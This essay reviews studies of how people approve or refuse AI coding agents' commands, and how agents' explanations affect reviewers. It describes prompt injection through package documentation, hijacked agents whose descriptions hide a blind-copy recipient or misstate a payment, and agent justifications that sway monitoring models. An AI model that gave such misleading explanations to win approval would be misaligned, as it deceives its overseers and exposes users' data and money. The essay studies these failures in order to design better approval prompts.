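The same announcement reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%. The approval rate doesn't show how often users are wrong. If 3% of the commands should be refused, users who made no mistakes would approve 97%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Even a reviewer who read both with equal care would reject many more plans. A plan covers a whole task, and a user can reject a harmless one because they prefer a different approach, whereas a permission request covers only one step, often in work the user has already agreed to. Users also see far more permission requests, dozens or hundreds a day by Anthropic's account. The difference in rejection rates therefore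 doesn't establish that people think harder about a proposal in ordinary language than about a command, although they may.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

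A lot of work happens without approval prompts, so what the prompts display makes no difference there. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### A one-minute game

Alex Wauters published a browser game in which the player approves or refuses a coding agent's commands for 60 seconds. His own account of the results, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Miss rates varied with the type of command:

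| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays cloud access keys | 35.0% |

Players did well on well-known dangerous commands. They did worse on commands that read credentials, even though the name of the credentials file is often in the argument. A command like `cat ~/.aws/credentials` doesn't look destructive, but understanding it takes very little knowledge of the shell.

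The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, it runs a script stored in the project. In the game, that script passed the analyzer's output to `curl`, which posted it to an outside server. The command didn't show this, but the agent's log just above the prompt included the full script. The log also included the agent's reassurance that the bundle analyzer was already set up in the project. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely. Some may also have stopped reading after the agent's reassurance.

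Two other threats, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, worked the same way. Players missed these three threats 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that sent data out or ran outside code.

Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes build files that the next build recreates, 45% of the time. They blocked a command that frees a network port 43% of the time, and one that points `npm` at a company's internal package server 59% of the time. Nearly 65% approved the harmful `npm run analyze`, while only 55% approved the harmless `rm -rf dist/`. Many players were apparently judging commands by how alarming they looked. Players who miss few threats may still block many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands.

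Wauters acknowledges the game's limits. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players to expect them, which should make people more suspicious than they are at work. The time limit should have made them more careless, since a typical play had about ten decisions, or six seconds each, and the game froze for a couple of seconds after a mistake. Miss rates rose toward the end of a play, but Wauters says this could be due to the stress of the clock running out rather than fatigue.

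The players chose to take part, many presumably after the game drew attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The figures also count plays, so one person could appear many times. Wauters says in the original post about the game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, that a few people sent made-up scores straight to the server.

The game is still not useful for estimating how many threats a developer would miss at work. The comparisons between commands are more trustworthy, because players faced all of them under the same time limit, and a few cheaters are unlikely to have produced an effect as large as the one for `npm run`.

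The right answer is sometimes unclear. Players split almost evenly on `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a shell settings file. The command is harmless if the file contains only settings, but it reveals secrets if the developer keeps access keys there, as many do. Real reviewers have an advantage because they know, or can check, what is on their own machine.

### Danger that isn't in the arguments

Even a skilled, attentive reader can't judge from a command like `python3 setup.py` alone whether it is safe to run. *Shall We Approve?* has a test set built around this problem, which pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that has the same user request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command cannot tell which task is dangerous.

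Willison describes an attack that could easily occur. A malicious package's documentation includes an instruction for the agent to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. The command downloads and runs a second package, which steals data. A reviewer would see a plausible package name and a plausible reason to run the command. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would catch this attack either.

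Raw arguments are most useful when the danger is visible in them, as with a wrong recipient, a path to a credentials file or a deletion that starts at the top of the disk. Even with the full event log, reviewers in the four-interface study approved 29 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (36%) and 10 of 40 that were visible in the call itself (25%). The numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. When the danger isn't visible in the call, the prompt has to show more than the call. The game suggests that the extra information has to be where the reviewer will look, because most players approved the `analyze` script even though it was on the screen.

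### Commands that reviewers don't read

Other evidence suggests that many people who could judge a command don't try. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. These people can presumably read a shell command. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review, so ignorance of the risk doesn't seem to be the reason.

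The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it includes people who approve only one type of action without checking, and doing so for requests to read project files may be sensible. The answers are also self-reports from people recruited through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. The researchers excluded well over half of the submissions, many because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

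*Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent did more than it should have, it was usually because a person had explicitly approved the action. In the paper's own interviews and survey, practitioners said that how closely they look depends on factors such as their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that designers not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

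A rough comparison of the three main studies also points toward attention:

| Study | Share of calls that were harmful | Time per decision | Harmful calls approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four interfaces, exact arguments | Half | 23 seconds (median) | 43% |
| Browser game | About a third | About 6 seconds | About a third |
| Anthropic's testers | One planted per session | Not reported | 86% |

Players who expected threats and had a six-second limit caught far more of them than testers who weren't expecting any and had no such limit. This comparison is only suggestive, because the people and the commands also differed. But if unreadable commands were the main problem, the players would probably have done much worse.

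For developers, paying attention to raw arguments probably matters more than being able to read them. The reverse may be true for people who have never used a shell, but none of the three studies tested such people on shell commands.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies clearly tested raw arguments alone. The second interface in the four-interface study showed them with a short description, and players of the game also saw the agent's log. Anthropic's testers probably saw descriptions on many of their prompts.

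Anthropic's design would need only a few changes. The experimenters would plant the same dangerous commands at random points in long sessions and randomly assign each tester to see an accurate description, the raw arguments or both. After a tester approved a planted command, the experimenters would show the same prompt again and ask what the command would do. Testers who could explain it would have been able to judge it but failed to do so through inattention or indifference, while those who still couldn't would have needed help reading it.

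Some of the planted commands should be dangerous because of their arguments and others because of a stored script they run, since showing the arguments alone can't reveal the second kind of danger. The sessions should also include harmless commands that look alarming, such as `rm -rf dist/`, so that a display isn't judged effective just because it makes people refuse everything.

The experiment wouldn't have to be larger than the one Anthropic has run. With 1,053 testers in three groups of 351, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 22% between two groups. Detecting a rise from 14% to 19% would take about 840 testers in each group.

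## Whether an explanation sways a reviewer who also sees the arguments

Most designers who distrust the agent's explanation would still keep it on the screen, next to the raw arguments or in a labeled box below them. This works only if the reviewer relies on the arguments when the two conflict. Researchers have tested that on language models and simulated reviewers, but there seems to be no published test on people answering an agent's approval prompts. The closest human evidence comes from studies of phone permission requests and of people checking an agent's finished work.

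### The same call on three cards

Kodathala and colleagues kept the tool calls the same and changed what the reviewer saw. Their narrated card shows only the agent's description. Their computed card, which code builds from the call, shows the tool, every recipient and the other arguments. It also includes the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted. A third version is the computed card without that box.

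In one example, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken over the agent, which adds a blind copy to an outside address. The narrated card contains only true statements about the email but leaves out the blind copy. The computed card names both recipients in its title and gives the number of recipients on a separate line.

The researchers gave both cards to 15 language models acting as reviewers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the narrated card and refused it when they saw the computed card. One model's reason for approving was that "The action matches the user's request exactly", but it refused the computed card because of the blind copy.

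The full test had 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model judged every request four times on each card, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

| Card | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 30% | 0% |
| Computed card with the agent's text | 98% | 16% |
| Computed card without the agent's text | About 98% | About 19% |

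The last row averages the figures that the paper gives for each model.

Models that saw only the agent's description could catch an attack if the description revealed it. They refused 96% of requests involving a web address with lookalike letters, because the agent had repeated the address in its description. They caught none of the requests with a hidden extra recipient. One harmful request and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no reviewer could have distinguished them using the descriptions alone.

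Most of the 16% refusal rate for harmless requests on the computed card came from a flaw in the test materials. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies with strings such as `<report placeholder>`, which the computed card displayed and the agent's description didn't. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The catch rate would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the flaw doesn't explain why it was high.

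Removing the agent's text from the computed card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly for eight models and fell for one. That may be chance, or the agent's sentence may have helped some models understand a placeholder.

So when the explanation and the arguments conflicted, these models went by the arguments. Other results suggest that models are easier to sway. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 poster by Za and colleagues, in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve actions that broke a policy. Anthropic's auto mode classifier did worse when it also read the agent's messages and tool output.

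The difference may depend on how much the arguments show about what a call will do. In the email example, the card shows the extra recipient whatever the explanation says. A command like `python3 setup.py` shows much less, so a reassuring explanation has more influence. The models' weakest results on the computed card fit this account. They caught only 88% of the calls in which the attacker had openly swapped one value for another, and the ones they missed had plausible new values.

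### Reviewers who believe the agent

Because people, unlike a language model, don't always read the whole card, Kodathala and colleagues also wrote simple programs to stand in for different kinds of human reviewer. One program compares the card with the user's task. Another decides from the agent's text whenever the card shows any.

The researchers tested these programs on 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's planted instruction, taken from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests. In each case, the agent requested the attacker's call but claimed it was the one the user wanted. With the narrated card, 54% of the attacks succeeded against the comparing reviewer. With the computed card, 3% succeeded, and all of those were actions that the client allowed without asking.

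The reviewer who trusted the agent's text did no better with the computed card. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either card, because the reviewer could still read the false explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5%.

The programs behaved as their authors had designed them to, so neither result is a discovery about reviewers. The comparing program is better than any person, as the researchers acknowledge. But the figures show how much depends on which kind of reviewer people resemble. Suppose a third of reviewers decide from the agent's text and the rest compare the card with the task:

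- With the agent's text on the card, attacks succeed ⅓ × 0.54 + ⅔ × 0.03 = 0.20, or 20% of the time.
- Without it, they succeed ⅓ × 0.05 + ⅔ × 0.03 = 0.04, or 4% of the time, if the careful reviewers do equally well without the text.

Nobody has measured the real share, and the same person may compare carefully in the morning and skim in the afternoon.

The researchers also simulated a reviewer who reads the main fields of the card but misses some differences. On a smaller set of forged descriptions, the attack succeeded every time with the narrated card and 10% of the time with the computed one. The 10% depends on miss rates that the researchers assumed rather than measured.

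Their mathematical proof has the same gap. It shows that nothing executes unless the user approves that exact action, but it assumes the user decides from the computed fields. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the proof-checking software found the obvious attack. The agent writes "send 5 to alice" as the explanation for a call that pays 500 to an attacker. The user believes the explanation and approves, and the user's phone signs the payment.

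No human took part in any of these tests, and the researchers make no claim about how often people would catch the attacks.

### Reasons in phone permission requests

Phone permission prompts have long shown users both kinds of text. When an app requests someone's location or contacts, the operating system displays which data it requested, and the developer, who wants the user to agree, can add a reason. The system's text corresponds to the raw arguments, and the developer's reason corresponds to the agent's explanation.

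In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) compared requests with and without a reason. Xu reports in course slides about the study (*Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*) that 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a reason and 66% of those without. The refusal rate was therefore about a quarter lower when a reason was given (26% rather than 34%).

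The content of the reason seems to have mattered little. Participants also saw a request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 reasons. According to Xu, they rated some reasons more highly than others, but approval didn't differ significantly between the reasons. If a weak reason works as well as a good one, people are responding to the presence of a reason without weighing what it says.

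Later experiments found partly different results. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people use mock-ups of 30 apps, each made in versions with and without a reason. Reasons again raised approval. People also rated their own decisions better when given a reason, including on how well informed they felt. The researchers used one standard wording to explain how and why the app needed the data, so they couldn't tell whether the content of a reason mattered.

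Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, varied the wording of permission requests in a study with 960 participants and found that it mattered. They contrast two requests to use a phone's camera. One says only that the app needs the camera to work correctly, while the other says that the app can't scan documents without it and promises that no personal data will leave the phone. People were more likely to approve the second, and felt better informed, more satisfied and more in control.

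That result is a concern for approval prompts. A user can judge whether a document scanner needs a camera, but cannot check the promise about personal data from the dialog. A dishonest developer or an agent following an attacker's instructions could make the same promise, and the user would presumably feel just as well informed.

Cao (2020) tracked how often 1,780 Android users in 10 countries granted and denied permission requests on their own phones over 30 days. In field data of this kind, users denied requests with an explanation about half as often as those without one. The difference remained after controlling for other factors, but developers chose which requests to explain, and apps that give explanations may be more trustworthy in ways the researchers didn't measure.

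The largest experiment, reported in *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), found that the reasons given for a request made no detectable difference. It showed 2,579 US Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-share app. Some requests included no reason. Others included an informative reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. The kind of app made a large difference, with 43% of participants refusing the wallpaper app, 17% the news app and 2% the ride-share app.

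Most participants probably hadn't absorbed the reasons, since only 32% could correctly identify the last one they had seen. Berke and Johnson repeated the analysis on those 829 people and still found no effect. But this check used only the ride-share app, which almost everyone had approved, so a reason could hardly have raised approval further. A reason could still have affected whether people shared their precise or approximate location, but it didn't.

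The studies suggest that giving a reason often raises approval modestly, and that people sometimes ignore the reason. They don't show whether a reason leads people to approve requests they should have refused, because none of them scored decisions as right or wrong. Higher approval could be good if the reason cleared up an unfounded worry.

The effect may well be larger for agents' commands. People generally know what a ride-share app does with a location, so the reason adds little, but a user who can't read `git clean -fdx` has only the explanation to rely on. Experienced developers might respond more like Berke and Johnson's participants and ignore the explanation because they already know enough from the kind of command.

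Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, surveyed 323 Android developers about requiring apps to give a reason when they request location. Most supported the idea, but the developers' comments repeatedly raised the concern that apps would give dishonest reasons.

### Cheaper checking or no checking

Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong output because nobody checked it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the claim that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the output easier to check.

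A simple calculation shows why the same explanation can push in both directions. Checking a command is worth the reviewer's time if

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that something is wrong with the command, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal it, *L* is the time a mistake would cost, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a reviewer thinks one command in 200 is wrong, checking catches 80% of problems, and a mistake costs two hours (7,200 seconds). The expected benefit of checking is then 0.005 × 0.8 × 7,200, or about 29 seconds. If the check takes 30 seconds, it isn't quite worth doing.

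An explanation that points to the flag that matters might cut the check to 10 seconds, which makes checking clearly worthwhile. But it may also reassure the reviewer. If they now think only one command in 1,000 is wrong, the expected benefit of checking falls to about 6 seconds, and they skip even the 10-second check. Reviewers respond to how much effort a check takes and how suspicious they are of the command, without doing this arithmetic, and an explanation usually affects both.

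An explanation helps a reviewer check an action only if it makes a claim that the arguments could contradict. The reviewer can easily compare "Sends the report to one person" with a list of two recipients, but "Shares the report as you asked" is compatible with almost any list. "This is safe" states a conclusion without giving the reviewer anything to look for in the arguments.

A detailed explanation can still mislead by leaving something out. An agent might explain that `-f` forces the cleanup and `-d` includes folders, but not mention `-x`. The reviewer would check two claims, find both correct and feel that they had examined the command. A breakdown of flags is safer when code produces it, because code can ensure that every flag is either covered or marked as unrecognized.

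*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, is the best evidence that help with checking can backfire. In three user studies, people reviewed the steps an agent had taken on a task. When the steps appeared as a long list of actions, people found the list overwhelming and missed errors. Summarizing groups of steps shortened the record but could hide the errors.

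The researchers then built an interface that organized the record by task requirement, so that a reviewer could go from a requirement to the steps behind it. It helped people find errors faster, but it also raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes the result as a larger gain in confidence than in accuracy. The interface put a green checkmark beside each requirement that it classified, sometimes wrongly, as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these checkmarks contributed to the increase in confidence.

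These people were reviewing finished work and had more time than anyone spends on an approval prompt. They also had a browser, and many did the task themselves, which a reviewer of a shell command can't safely do. The researchers leave open whether the extra confidence leads to worse decisions. But a short description above a command, like a checkmark, is easy to see and looks like the result of a check. If an interface built for finding errors can make people too confident, a description that wasn't designed to help find them could easily do the same.

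### Five ways to handle the agent's text

Designers have proposed several ways to keep the explanation from displacing the arguments. Few have been tested, and most of the tests used models.

| Remedy | Tested on language models? | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the arguments first | No | No |
| Label the agent's text as untrusted | Yes: 98% of harmful requests refused | No |
| Show the explanation only on request | Not separately | No |
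| Warn when the explanation and the call disagree | No | No |
| Leave out the agent's text | Yes: about 98% refused | Only in phone permission requests |

The easiest change is to put the arguments first. Claude Code's sample prompt has the description above the command, so a reviewer reads the agent's interpretation before the command itself. Reversing the order might lead people to form their own view first. But people who can't read commands might skip straight to the description, in which case the order would make no difference. The four-interface study added exact arguments to a short description, but it didn't vary which came first.

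A label such as "Agent's explanation (not checked)" identifies who wrote the text. The 15 models did equally well with a labeled box and with no box, so the label may have contributed nothing, but no version showed the same text without the label. The difficulty for people is that the label appears on every prompt and most explanations are accurate, so after a few hundred correct sentences marked "not checked", a reviewer has good reason to believe the next one.

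Hiding the agent's explanation behind a button makes the reviewer look at the arguments first and keeps the explanation available. Kodathala and colleagues do this on their phone card, where the agent's text stays collapsed until the user opens it, but they didn't test whether this changes anyone's decisions. The people who most need help with a command are also the most likely to open the explanation, so hiding it does little to protect them from a false one. The button would help them more if it opened a description from an independent explainer.

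A warning that the explanation and the arguments disagree would direct the reviewer's attention to the prompts that need it. However, disagreement is hard to detect. Code can check whether an explanation names one address and the call contains another, but in the email example the explanation was incomplete without contradicting the call. A second model could look for omissions, though it would have to read the agent's text, which might mislead it. If warnings usually work, reviewers will also take the absence of one as a sign that someone has checked, as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants may have done with the green checkmarks.

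The client could make disagreements easier to detect by asking the agent for a specific prediction instead of a free-form sentence. For example, before running `git clean -fdx`, the agent would have to list the files it expects to delete. If it lists `build/` and `node_modules/`, but Git's preview also includes `.env`, ordinary code can display the warning "The agent did not expect to delete `.env`." This would catch an honest mistake. A manipulated agent could list `.env` to avoid the warning, but the reviewer would then see the file in the agent's list. This method only works for actions whose effects the client can preview or read from the call, and nobody seems to have tried it on reviewers.

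Leaving out the agent's text protected the simulated reviewer who believed whatever the agent wrote, and the language models caught no fewer harmful requests without it. But it also leaves the user without an explanation of the call's purpose, so a user who sees an unexpected message to the facilities team may refuse a step that would have helped. The tests by Kodathala and colleagues could hardly detect that loss, because their requests were short and the task explained most of them.

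A narrower version, close to Weng's division of labor, would let the agent fill in only a field such as "Needed because", so that a description like "Remove build artifacts" couldn't replace a list of files. The agent could still give a false purpose, and the 2014 permission study suggests that even an uninformative reason may raise approval.
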